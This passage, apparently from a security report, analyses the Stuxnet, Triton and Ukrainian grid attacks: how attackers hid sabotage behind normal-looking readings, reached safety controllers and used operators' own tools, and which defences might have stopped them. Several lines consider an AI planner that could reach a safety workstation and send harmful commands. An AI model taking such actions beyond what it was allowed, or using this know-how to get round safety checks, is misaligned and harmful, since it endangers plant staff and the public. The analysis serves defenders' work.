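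During each run, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program and a separate routine that runs ten times a second and is meant for urgent events. Symantec points out that if this routine handled emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed the trouble could not have shut the machines down safely.

But the Cascade Protection System still worked. When a rotor cracked, the system would isolate it, and the exhaust valves would release the extra pressure. The attackers could have prevented this with a small part of the code they had already written for the overpressure attack. Langner takes their decision not to do so as evidence that they didn't want a catastrophe. But they may have stopped relying on that code. Langner notes that Iran changed the layout of its cascades over time, and that such changes would have made the overpressure attack useless.

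### Two explanations for a normal-looking display

Langner and Symantec give different explanations of why the rotor-speed attack would not have shown on a display. According to Langner, the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that this attack replayed recorded signals. He says only the overpressure attack used replay, and the method it used wouldn't have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the drives. Monitoring software reads the rotor speeds from the controller's memory, which the normal program keeps up to date. That program was suspended during the attack, so the memory kept the last values from before it. Rotor speed is normally constant, so the frozen values would have looked right.

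Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded the drives' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, during the sabotage. Stuxnet had replaced the software library that the Windows computer used to communicate with the controller, and it did this through its own version.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Langner rules out the recording and replay of signals inside the controller, whereas Symantec's playback was on a different machine, so the mechanisms they describe could both have affected the same reading. The later Symantec report, by McDonald and colleagues, fits this interpretation, although it neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier claim. It lists the library functions that each version intercepted. The functions for reading and writing individual values, which seem to be the ones the earlier claim refers to, are listed for the later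 versions but not for the 2007 version, which replayed signals inside the controller.

It is unclear which explanation mattered at Natanz. Langner found no WinCC screens in any footage from the control rooms, though he says there may have been some elsewhere, such as in the cascade hall. If staff used other software to monitor the rotor speeds, they may not have seen the playback that Symantec described.

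The playback that Symantec described falsified readings only in programs on an infected computer, so an engineer with a clean laptop could have bypassed it. Old values in the controller's memory would have shown up on the clean laptop too. Neither method could have changed the reading of an instrument that measured a rotor's speed without going through the controller.

### How the code gained a trusted position

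Stuxnet's makers had no account at Natanz, and their target controllers were probably not connected to the internet. They got in through the engineering workstation, usually a laptop. Stuxnet infected the laptop and replaced the library that the laptop used to exchange programs with the controllers. When an engineer connected to the right kind of controller, Stuxnet could load its own code. When the engineer read the program back to check it, the library returned a copy without Stuxnet's code.

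Stuxnet's makers also had to know the plant. Boden had learned his network on the job, but they needed intelligence on the cascades, and Langner suggests that whoever supplied it may have known the plant intimately. The 2007 version got the remaining details on site from the labels that the plant's engineers had given to valves and sensors. McDonald and colleagues found that it looked for labels that fitted the numbering of cascade modules at Natanz and then chose the six cascades that matched best. The labels served as the map that Zhou and colleagues withheld from the AI agents in their test.

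On Windows computers, the 2010 versions of Stuxnet exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and used digital certificates stolen from two companies to pass as legitimate software. Inside the controllers, Stuxnet needed no such flaws or certificates. The controllers allow a program to overwrite the memory that holds sensor readings, for example, and an engineering workstation to change what they run. Langner says that the worst vulnerabilities in industrial control are features, not bugs. A software supplier can fix a bug quickly, but removing a feature means changing a product that many plants depend on. Siemens took two years to patch a weakness in its engineering software that Stuxnet had used to spread, and when Langner wrote in 2013, several of the features had no patch.

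Contractors probably carried the malware in. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers hit one of them three times and another twice. Langner argues that these companies had weaker security than the plant and staff with legitimate business there, so their engineers would sooner or later take an infected laptop or USB stick past the guards and plug it into the most sensitive systems. Symantec says only that a willing or unknowing third party may have introduced the malware. If Langner is right, the carriers were insiders by CISA's definition, though they didn't know they were carrying it.

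Langner thinks that contractors also spread the malware around the world, by carrying it to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further. By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. His explanation is better than the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner says this cannot have happened, because an infected controller holds only the attack code and nothing that could infect a computer.

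Stuxnet's makers could not easily shut it down after releasing it. The known versions had built-in end dates, 4 July 2009 for the 2007 version and 24 June 2012 for the later ones, but these only stopped it from spreading. Symantec found a routine that uninstalled Stuxnet, but it removed files from Windows computers, and Langner found nothing that would switch off the code already in the controllers. He suggests that the makers could have done that only by phoning Natanz or Tehran.

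That claim may be slightly too strong. Symantec describes how updates could pass between infected computers inside isolated networks, so the makers could in principle have sent a version that cleaned the controllers. Such an update might not have reached every laptop, and Iran closed this route in August 2010 by blocking connections to the command servers. After that, the code in any infected controller would have kept running on its own schedule until somebody reloaded the controller from a clean computer.

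### Sabotage that looks like unreliability

Langner calls Stuxnet a low-yield weapon, designed to do limited damage so that the victim blames poor equipment or engineering. He estimates that well over half of its development cost was spent on hiding the attack.

The attackers might have preferred slow damage because Iran had many spare centrifuges. In the summer of 2010, it had about 4,000 machines running and another 5,000 in reserve. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, and that destroying all the running machines at once would have delayed it no longer. Iran would also have learned from a mass failure that somebody was attacking the plant. Slow damage kept the engineers searching for a fault in their own work, and might have led them to doubt that they could run the design at all.

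The Institute for Science and International Security instead infers that the attackers replaced the overpressure attack in 2009 because they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than it could. It says the rotor-speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit.

Both sides infer the attackers' intentions from code. Langner's reading fits the overpressure attack well, since its makers programmed it to stop under certain conditions and to empty the cascade at the end. It is less convincing for the rotor-speed attack, which had no comparable way to check the machines' condition. Langner himself thinks the attackers cared less about discovery by the time of that attack.

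### How many centrifuges broke

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, made the best-known estimate. They found that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that the machines had broken. They judged that this exceeded the usual failure rate and that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

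Their evidence came from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors monitor Natanz. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the number of installed machines peaked at 8,692 in the report of 16 November 2009, and by 18 February 2010 Iran had withdrawn about 1,000 of them, roughly a ninth. That is close to the 984 machines in six full cascades. Langner thinks that one monitoring computer probably served six cascades, and Stuxnet would have used such a computer to start its attack on all of them together. The match may point to Stuxnet, but operators could also have taken six cascades out of service together for ordinary maintenance.

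The version of Stuxnet responsible for most known infections dates from March 2010, after the withdrawals, according to Symantec's samples. Among the known versions with a rotor-speed attack, only the one from June 2009 can have caused them. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave a matching date in late 2010, when he said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. He was not necessarily saying that it had broken anything.

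*Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reported that over about six months IAEA inspectors watched on camera as Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges and then brought in hundreds of new ones. This doesn't prove that the dismantled centrifuges were broken. Langner pointed out in 2011 that outsiders didn't know whether the objects on camera were damaged centrifuges.

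There is also little sign of lasting harm to production. At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more than 984 machines and that the next inspection would settle the matter. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, concluded from the inspectors' February 2011 figures that Iran's output of enriched uranium had remained steady. Langner accepted in his 2013 paper that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce production.

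The overpressure attack is harder still to assess, because it was designed to look like unreliability and the plant really was unreliable. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that up to 20 per cent of the machines crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, close to the 18 per cent its model predicted. It also compared the uranium fed into the plant with the enriched uranium that came out. The normal ratio is about 10 to 1, but Iran used more feed than that for most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009. The extra gas may have gone into the dump tanks, as it would after an attack. The institute says that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes, and that the plant's other problems probably account for some of the waste. It calls its conclusion preliminary.

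### What could have exposed it

By Langner's account, staff at Natanz had several ways to detect the rotor-speed attack:

- *Sound.* 164 machines slowing from 63,000 rpm to 120 and speeding up again would have changed the noise in the cascade hall. Someone with experience could have heard it, but only by taking off their protective headset at the right time.
- *Unusual traffic.* An infected monitoring computer kept asking the controllers for data that had no part in the plant's normal program. Langner's team picked this up within hours in its laboratory and measured a request every five seconds. Symantec describes a check every five minutes, which would have been easier to miss.
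- *Direct inspection.* The attack stopped the controller's normal program for up to an hour. The diagnostic tools in the engineering software could have revealed this, as could test code added by an engineer. On Windows computers, a simple search for the name of one file would have been enough.

Symantec found that the routines that hid Stuxnet's code were entirely in the altered library on the infected computer. An engineer who read the controller's program from a clean computer would therefore have seen the foreign code, which strengthens the case for inspection.

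Staff would have needed a reason to run any of these checks. The display was normal, centrifuges had always broken, and the attack stressed the rotors in two ways, so the failed ones would not all have pointed to the same cause. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that in 2010 the team did no testing of its own and followed his group's findings.

Stuxnet came to light on 17 June 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported it. According to Langner, the Windows flaws and stolen certificates that helped the new version spread so well also made it easy to recognise as serious. The 2007 version used none of these and looked like an ordinary Siemens project file, apart from a missing copyright notice and licence terms.

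### An older attack on calculations

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described malware they call fast16, which falsified calculations instead of sensor readings. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026) reports that it dates from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It could also spread through a facility so that every computer gave the same wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a doubtful calculation on a colleague's machine would then have got the same result.

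The evidence about fast16's target is thin. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne named three engineering and simulation packages as possible targets but has not identified the exact program files the malware was looking for. One of the packages, LS-DYNA, has been linked to Iran's nuclear weapons work. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a separate analysis of the code that interferes with physics simulations, treats Iran's use of LS-DYNA as plausible, but that does not show that fast16 changed a result there. Fast16 also may not be older than the Stuxnet project as a whole, whose first known servers also date from 2005.

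## Triton, 2017: malicious code in a safety controller

Stuxnet had taken over a protection system to break centrifuges. In 2017, attackers put malicious code into the safety controllers of an oil refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, where disabling the protection could have killed people. The code, which security companies call Triton, Trisis or HatMan, had bugs and twice caused the controllers to shut the refinery down. Engineers blamed the first shutdown, in June, on a mechanical fault, but the second, in August, led investigators to the code.

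US prosecutors have charged a Russian government programmer, Evgeny Gladkikh, over the attack. No court had tested their allegations when the Department of Justice announced them in March 2022 in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The indictment does not name the refinery. According to Hart Energy, the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) also uses that name, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cautioned that no third party had confidently identified the company.

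### What a safety controller does

A refinery heats flammable material under pressure. When the process passes a limit, the safety controllers might stop a machine that is running dangerously, or shut off a gas and the heat under it. In *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis of the code, the US industrial security company Dragos explained that safety controllers usually drive actuators that prevent the ordinary control system from continuing the process. Otherwise the ordinary controllers, still following their setpoints, could keep the dangerous process running.

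Engineers put safety functions in separate equipment because the ordinary control system may have caused the danger. A bug that makes a controller hold a fuel valve open may disable a safety function in the same controller. A separate safety program can also be small and change rarely, so engineers can check it thoroughly. They build the equipment to a stricter standard, with error-correcting memory, duplicate parts, and a bias toward stopping the process when something is wrong. In many designs, the output cards move to a safe state on their own if the main processors fail.

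An example with invented numbers shows how much the separation matters. Suppose that a process goes past its limits once every ten years, and that the safety controller fails to act one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, an accident would happen once in 10,000 years on average. Now suppose that an intruder causes one in every hundred of these events, and disables the safety controller first. Those events alone would cause an accident every 1,000 years on average, however reliable the safety controller is otherwise.

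### Three processors, one program

The refinery used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on the outputs every cycle. If one module's outputs differ from those of the other two, the controller treats that module as faulty and takes it out of service. An electrical disturbance that flips a bit in one module therefore cannot cause a wrong safety decision.

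Voting makes the controller much more reliable as long as the modules fail at random. If each module fails with probability *p* over some period, the vote can go wrong only when at least two fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at one in a thousand, this probability is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single module.

The formula assumes that the modules fail independently. But the controller is built to run the same program in all three, so a false program loaded into it reaches every module. The modules then calculate the same wrong answer and vote unanimously. If *q* is the probability of that happening, the total is roughly 3*p*² + *q*, and adding a fourth or fifth module does not reduce *q*. Joe Weiss, co-author of the Maroochy reconstruction, wrote in Control Global's *Implications of the Triconex safety system hack* (2017) that "Triple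 redundancy does not equal cyber security".

### The route to the safety controllers

The attackers had entered the company's office network by May 2017. E&E News, which investigated the case, and Idaho National Laboratory both blame a badly configured firewall. From the office network, the attackers reached the historian, a server that stores past plant readings, and collected log data about the safety system. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors say the attackers used the historian and stolen credentials to log in remotely to an engineering workstation. The workstation belonged to the distributed control system, the ordinary controllers and operator stations that ran the refinery, but it was also connected to the safety controllers.

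Idaho National Laboratory dates this login to around 29 May. The attackers installed a back door on the workstation the same day. They preferred to work outside normal hours, and they used remote-login tools that administrators also use, which made their activity look like routine maintenance. They gave their program the name of a genuine Schneider Electric tool for reading the safety system's logs.

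Once the attackers were on the workstation, they needed no further credentials for the controllers. Idaho National Laboratory describes the programming connection as unauthenticated. Like the stations at Maroochy, the safety controllers could not check who was sending them instructions.

Accounts differ on how long the intrusion took. Jeffries and colleagues cite Mandiant, a security company that investigated at the refinery, as finding that the attackers were in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. That would put their arrival well before May 2017, when the indictment's account begins. But that figure may come from an intrusion at another site. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, later found the same group at a second critical infrastructure facility, and Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* gives a period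 of almost a year for that intrusion.

### The key

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is set to Program but not when it is set to Run. An engineer is supposed to turn the key to Program to load a change and then turn it back.

Prosecutors say the attackers discovered that some of the refinery's controllers would not accept new code until somebody turned a key, while others were already in program mode. They installed Triton on one of the controllers in program mode in June, and started from another in August. It is unclear how many controllers staff had left in program mode, or why, though it may have saved engineers a walk to the cabinet. The attackers' choice of controllers suggests that the key blocked new code wherever staff used it properly.

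According to Idaho National Laboratory, alarms on the operators' screens showed that controllers were in program mode, but the operators dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge such alarms once a day. An alarm that stays on for weeks does not change when an attacker exploits a switch left in program mode. Schneider Electric's later advice to owners included setting up this kind of alarm, which would have added little at a plant where staff acknowledged it daily and left the key in program mode.

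### Two shutdowns

On 2 June the attackers loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller, which handled tasks such as sulphur recovery and burner control. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider Electric's engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. The engineers at Maroochy also suspected an ordinary fault at first, but they kept investigating because the faults continued. At the refinery, a single shutdown with a plausible explanation gave nobody a reason to check the workstation for intruders, and the attackers had two more months to work.

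They used the time to improve Triton and to collect more credentials with software they installed on the historian. On 4 August they loaded a new version of Triton onto another controller, and within hours it had copied itself to others. At 7:43 that evening the safety system shut the refinery down again. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers involved. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, which reproduces the opening of the E&E News investigation, mentions two emergency shutdown systems. Both counts may be right if each system contained several controllers.

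The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, and the process had no fault. The controllers triggered the shutdown because a check comparing the program code in their redundant processors failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to software bugs in Triton.

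The redundant processors did help to expose the attack, although not in the way the vote is meant to. It seems that the false code had not taken hold identically in all of them, and the comparison detected the difference. Jeffries and colleagues fairly credit the controller's internal checks with stopping the malware, but a version without the bugs would have passed. The more dependable part of the design was the rule that a controller stops the plant when it detects a possible fault in itself.

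The shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory describes it as complete and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is small for a large refinery. E&E News says that only part of the complex went offline, which fits that figure better.

This time the owners called in security specialists. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which held 37.5 per cent of Petro Rabigh, sent a team. They found the plant in a "state of panic", where nobody could rule out that a malicious insider had caused the shutdown. They soon found the Triton files, along with a lot of unrelated malware. No antivirus product detected Triton at the time. According to the FBI, the attackers broke in again after the August attack and searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded.

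With hindsight, Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs that staff might have noticed before the August shutdown, and judged 14 of them relatively easy to see. One was traffic between the safety workstation and the controllers outside working hours. The laboratory thinks acting on these signs could have cut the time needed to recognise the attack to under ten days. But many of them would have been noticeable only to someone already watching the safety network, and the laboratory says nobody examined that network thoroughly after June.

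### What the attackers wanted

The investigators agree that Triton changed the controller's built-in software in memory, so that whoever had installed it could read and alter the controller's memory and run new code there. Dragos concluded in December 2017 that the malware exploited no vulnerability in the product, but later analysis showed that it did. Jeffries and colleagues describe how Triton used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's built-in software to gain full privileges.

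Nobody has shown what the attackers would have done next. Dragos wrote its report without two of the files, which it believed contained the new safety logic. Jeffries et al. and the FBI, who had more evidence, describe a tool for general control of the safety system rather than instructions for a particular accident.

In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, Mandiant's investigators judged with moderate confidence that the attackers shut the plant down by mistake while building the capability to cause physical damage. The attackers already had access to the distributed control system, as Tripwire reports, and could have stopped the refinery from there, so their move to the safety controllers suggests that they wanted more than a shutdown. In *TRISIS Takeaways*, Jimmy Wylie, Dragos's lead analyst on the case, also thinks a shutdown is unlikely to have been the only goal, because simple commands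 to the safety system would have achieved it without the hidden code. He describes Triton as a tool for keeping access, probably for use together with an attack on the ordinary control system. That attack would push the process into danger while Triton kept the safety controllers from responding.

Others saw a test or a reconnaissance that went wrong. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that the attackers may have set off the shutdown while exploring how the system worked, for later use. Denbow (2018), a former instrumentation marketing manager, writes in his column *Process plants as weapons of war* that the attack could have been either development testing for a much larger operation or economic disruption. He doubted that Triton could destroy the plant.

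Denbow's doubt now looks weaker, because it rested partly on the mistaken belief that Triton exploited no flaw in the controllers. According to Jeffries and colleagues, researchers have since confirmed Triton's capability in test environments. Dragos had a better reason for caution. To cause a disaster, attackers need to know in detail where the process becomes dangerous without the safety controller and has no mechanical protection to fall back on, and Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this through network espionage alone. Prosecutors allege that the attackers knew how to disable the refinery's safety shutdown in a way that could cause catastrophic failure. The public summaries do not show the basis for this allegation.

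The intrusion could have been both preparation for an attack and a failed test, because people who prepare an attack also test their tools. There is strong evidence that the capability was meant for harm, since secret control over a safety controller has few other uses. There is much less evidence that the attackers intended an accident in June or August 2017. Both shutdowns came within minutes or hours of installation, before anyone had done anything dangerous to the process. The group appears to have continued its programme afterwards. According to the Department of Justice, it researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

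### Separate on paper

The refinery had the separate layers that safety engineering calls for, each with its own hardware. But the layers were connected by a workstation that could reach both, the network between them, and a set of administrator credentials. Anyone who gained control of these could defeat both layers together, which is the one-in-a-hundred case in the calculation above.

Plants usually connect the layers for good reasons. Operators want to see the safety system's readings beside their own, and a shared network saves wiring and support. Dragos compares the main ways to connect them:

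| Design | What an intruder on the ordinary control network can reach | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | The safety controllers, including the service that programs them | Very little, and it costs least |
| Firewall that lets readings out and blocks commands and programming | The readings, unless the firewall has a weakness | Remote programming, because engineers must go to the safety workstation in person |
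| Completely separate safety network | No direct route | Use of the safety sensors' data for ordinary control |

The second design works only if the workstation that programs the safety controllers is behind the firewall too. Otherwise the intruder can send the changes from a machine the firewall has to trust, as the Triton attackers did. A one-way link, which physically cannot carry traffic back towards the safety system, removes the need to trust the firewall's software. The FBI and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) recommends such links.

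Weiss goes further. He argues that safety and non-safety systems should share no sensors, actuators or operator displays, and that a plant where they do has effectively lost its safety system. He describes a large power plant that lost the control logic in every processor of its distributed control system after an action on the network. It escaped catastrophic damage because it still had hard-wired analogue safety equipment, which ran no program that could be lost. Weiss does not name the plant, so the story is hard to check, but the tank's float switch is useful for the same reason.

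The key switch is a weaker barrier than the float switch, even though a person has to turn it, because software can ignore its position. Wylie notes that the controller's operating modes are effective at preventing an initial infection but do nothing once an attacker has compromised the controller. That makes sense if the controller's own software has to read the switch's position and act on it. The float switch cuts the pump's power itself. A key switch that physically disconnected the programming line would be closer to an independent barrier, though somebody would still have to remember to turn it back.

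### Guidance since the attack

In late 2017, Schneider Electric issued recommendations that appeared to address what had gone wrong. It advised owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave them in program mode, and never connect the programming workstation to any other network. In June 2018 the company released a version of the controller's software that fixed the flaw. Newer models also dropped two built-in accounts that owners could not remove, and required the workstation and the controller to verify each other's identity. The FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions were still in use and that attackers could design similar malware for other makers' safety systems.

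The FBI also recommended formal procedures for changing the key position and regular audits of the keys. These are more useful than an alarm alone, because someone then has to ask why a switch is in program mode. CISA urged owners to test manual controls regularly. Jeffries and colleagues recommended protections that an intruder cannot reach over a network, such as pressure relief valves, dikes around hazardous materials, and safety logic built from relays. Relay logic is slower to change than a program, which is mostly an advantage here.

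The rules on separating control and safety systems have changed less. In 2017 Weiss complained that industry standards, including the American ISA 84, still allowed plants to mix the two, which nuclear plants may not do. The practice continued in 2023, as the combined designs in NIST's guide show. All of this advice is voluntary for most owners, and it takes effect only when they replace equipment that can run for decades.

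CISA's 2025 principles advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, but an AI planner could interfere with a safety system even if nobody asked it to make those decisions. If it could log in to an engineering workstation like the refinery's, and someone had left the safety controller's key switch in program mode, it would have the access that the Triton attackers spent weeks acquiring.

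## Ukraine's power grid, 2015 to 2022: outages caused with the operators' own tools

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Attackers cut power in Ukraine again in December 2016 and October 2022. Each time they used the functions that the grid's staff use to run it.

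Unlike Boden, who had worked for Maroochy's supplier, these attackers began as outsiders, and they spent more than six months gaining access for the 2015 attack. By the last stage they had valid credentials, knowledge of the network and control of the system that operated the substations. The substations could not distinguish their commands from a dispatcher's, so that stage is a fair precedent for a disloyal employee or an adversarial planner. The earlier stages are a poorer guide, because the intruders left traces for months that defenders could have found, whereas an owner who installs a planner gives it access on the first day.

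Electricity reaches customers through substations, where transformers change the voltage and heavy switches called circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Dispatchers in a control room open and close the breakers through SCADA. At each substation, a controller called a remote terminal unit sends readings to the control room and carries out the dispatchers' commands.

### December 2015: the dispatchers' consoles

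The best public account of the intrusion rests largely on interviews. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on a US government team's interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, but the team could not independently review the technical evidence. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) comes from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute whose team had seen some of the forensic data. The SANS team was privately sceptical at first, because companies often blame hackers for ordinary faults, as people did over the pump in Illinois. Malware samples and accounts from operators who had been on duty changed their minds.

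The attackers sent company staff emails with infected Office documents. Enabling a document's macros installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gave the attackers access to the office network. They stole passwords, apparently by recording keystrokes, and used them to connect remotely to the control network. The remote connections seem to have required only a password. Each of the three companies used a different control program, and the attackers learned to operate all three.

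The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. According to CISA, several people operated the breakers at once, some using remote-administration tools already on the companies' computers and others running the control software from outside over a remote connection. They also took over the operators' workstations, locking out the dispatchers on duty while the breakers opened. One company, Kyivoblenergo, reported losing 30 substations from about 3:35 p.m. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 across all three companies and suspected the true total was higher, as it must be if Kyivoblenergo's figure is right.

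E-ISAC and SANS found that the attackers caused the outage by using the control software, and that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor KillDisk, a program that erases files, contained anything capable of causing it. Much of the early coverage had blamed this malware, which helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery.

The attackers put considerable effort into slowing the recovery. They wiped workstations and servers. They also overwrote the firmware of the converters that linked SCADA to substation equipment, so a dispatcher with a repaired workstation still could not have closed a breaker remotely. They scheduled the backup power supplies for some servers to switch off. They also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, probably to frustrate customers, although E-ISAC and SANS first suspected that the aim was to hide the extent of the outage from the operators.

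The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Kyivoblenergo reported a three-hour outage, and SecurityWeek gives a maximum of six hours for the attack as a whole. The control systems took much longer to recover. When CISA published its account in February 2016, two months after the attack, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of the country's consumers. They add that the affected companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

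### December 2016: commands sent by software

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut power at a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Figures for this outage come from weaker sources. A set of teaching notes (LMU, 2026) reports a loss of about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, for one hour. A student paper, *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Vanlyssel, 2024), reports that the outage lasted just over an hour. Neither source reports how many customers lost power.

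This time the attackers used malware instead of people at the consoles. ESET, a Slovak security company, named it Industroyer, and Dragos named it CRASHOVERRIDE. It sent the breakers commands in the standard message formats that control centres and substations use with each other. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper, describes this as the first grid attack in which malware produced the physical effect semi-autonomously. Recorded Future, a security company whose account draws on Robert M. Lee of Dragos, explains that the malware relied more on legitimate grid operations than on software flaws. This leaves a defender few options once the malware is in place.

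Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* judged that the malware's makers had designed a framework they could reuse against grids in other countries. A simplified version appeared in 2022, but again in Ukraine. The malware's link to the outage took time to establish, and in August 2017 E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* still described it as "reportedly used" in the attack.

The malware did little damage for something so elaborate, and Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the blackout was only a first step. The attackers had also brought a tool to disable protective relays. A protective relay monitors a line and opens the breaker when it detects a dangerous condition, such as a short circuit. It protects a power line roughly as the Triconex controllers protected the Saudi refinery. The tool exploited a flaw in a Siemens relay that, according to Vanlyssel, left the relay useless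 until somebody restarted it. Siemens had issued a fix in 2015, and although many Ukrainian relays did not have it, the attempt failed.

Slowik thinks the attackers hoped to cause a wider outage and a destructive event. The order of the steps makes this plausible. A disabled relay does no harm while its line carries no power, but it becomes dangerous when crews reconnect the line, perhaps in a hurry and with their screens wiped. If a fault occurred then, nothing would disconnect the line before the fault damaged equipment. Crews had ended the 2015 outage within hours by switching by hand. If the tool had worked, the same response could have completed the attack. This is an inference from the design of the tool, since the later steps never happened.

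### October 2022: a function of the control software

The third attack took less equipment than the other two. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe an incident that their company, Mandiant, investigated at an unnamed Ukrainian organisation. They attribute it to Sandworm, a group that they link to Russian military intelligence and that researchers also blame for the two earlier outages.

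The intruders were in the organisation's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. The system ran MicroSCADA, a commercial product with its own programming language, which engineers use to automate routine work, and a utility that runs programs written in it. On 10 October the attackers used the utility to run their own commands, which the server would have relayed to the substations by its usual route. Power went out, and the investigators think the commands were instructions to open breakers, although they could not recover them.

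Security specialists call this use of already installed software "living off the land". It saves work, and Proska and colleagues estimate that the attackers may have prepared this part of the operation in two months or less. It is also hard to detect. The utility belonged on that server, so defenders would have had to notice that it was being used in an unusual way.

The version of MicroSCADA in use was out of support and let outside programs use the scripting interface by default. Its maker had turned that access off by default in newer versions in 2014, so an upgrade would have closed this route, or at least forced the attackers to look for another. The upgraded system would still have been able to send commands to substations, though, because a control system is useless without that ability. Langner had made the same point about the Siemens controllers at Natanz, whose worst weaknesses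 were legitimate product features.

Proska and colleagues do not say how many customers lost power, how long the outage lasted or how the organisation restored supply. The effects would be hard to isolate in any case, because the outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Two days after the outage, the attackers wiped computers in the office network but left the SCADA server alone. The attackers had already removed traces from that server by other means, so the investigators suspect poor coordination between the attackers' teams.

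The attackers used fewer tools each time. In 2015 they operated the controls remotely, wiped disks, ruined converters and flooded telephone lines. By 2022 their work on the control network was essentially a list of commands. Proska and colleagues attribute this to the faster pace of wartime operations. It also suggests that an attacker needs few tools once the control system will carry out his commands.

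### Past the login

A second check on remote connections, such as a code from a separate device, could have kept the 2015 attackers out, because the stolen passwords alone would not have been enough. E-ISAC and SANS recommend such a check. Once the attackers were using the dispatchers' own software, they faced no further checks. E-ISAC and SANS judge that allowing only approved programs to run would not have prevented the outages, because the attackers used approved programs.

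E-ISAC and SANS also consider making substations accept commands only from authorised machines. This would stop an intruder who sends commands from another machine on the network. It might have hindered the 2016 malware, depending on which machine it ran on. But it would not have stopped the 2015 attackers, who sent commands from the dispatchers' workstations, or the 2022 attackers, whose commands apparently came from the SCADA server.

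They also suggest limiting what an authorised position can do. One workstation could control the breakers in the east of the region and another those in the west, so an intruder at either could black out only half the region. The same limit would work on a planner, whatever its reasons for sending a harmful command. Another suggestion is that the software ask the operator to confirm each command. This would catch slips but do much less against an attacker who has taken over the workstation and can confirm the command himself.

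None of the commands was strange on its own, since dispatchers routinely open breakers for maintenance or to shift load from one line to another. Switching off 30 substations in one afternoon is not normal, but each substation received only its own commands. To catch the pattern, a company would need to check all the commands together, on equipment that the dispatchers' workstations cannot alter.

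CISA advises owners to make contingency plans for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The agency had hijacked systems in mind, but a designer could apply the same advice to an adversarial planner.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and cold, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers attacks on wind and solar farms and on a large plant that produces heat and electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, adds an attack on a smaller plant of the same kind.

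| Site | What the attackers did | What kept running, and why |
|---|---|---|
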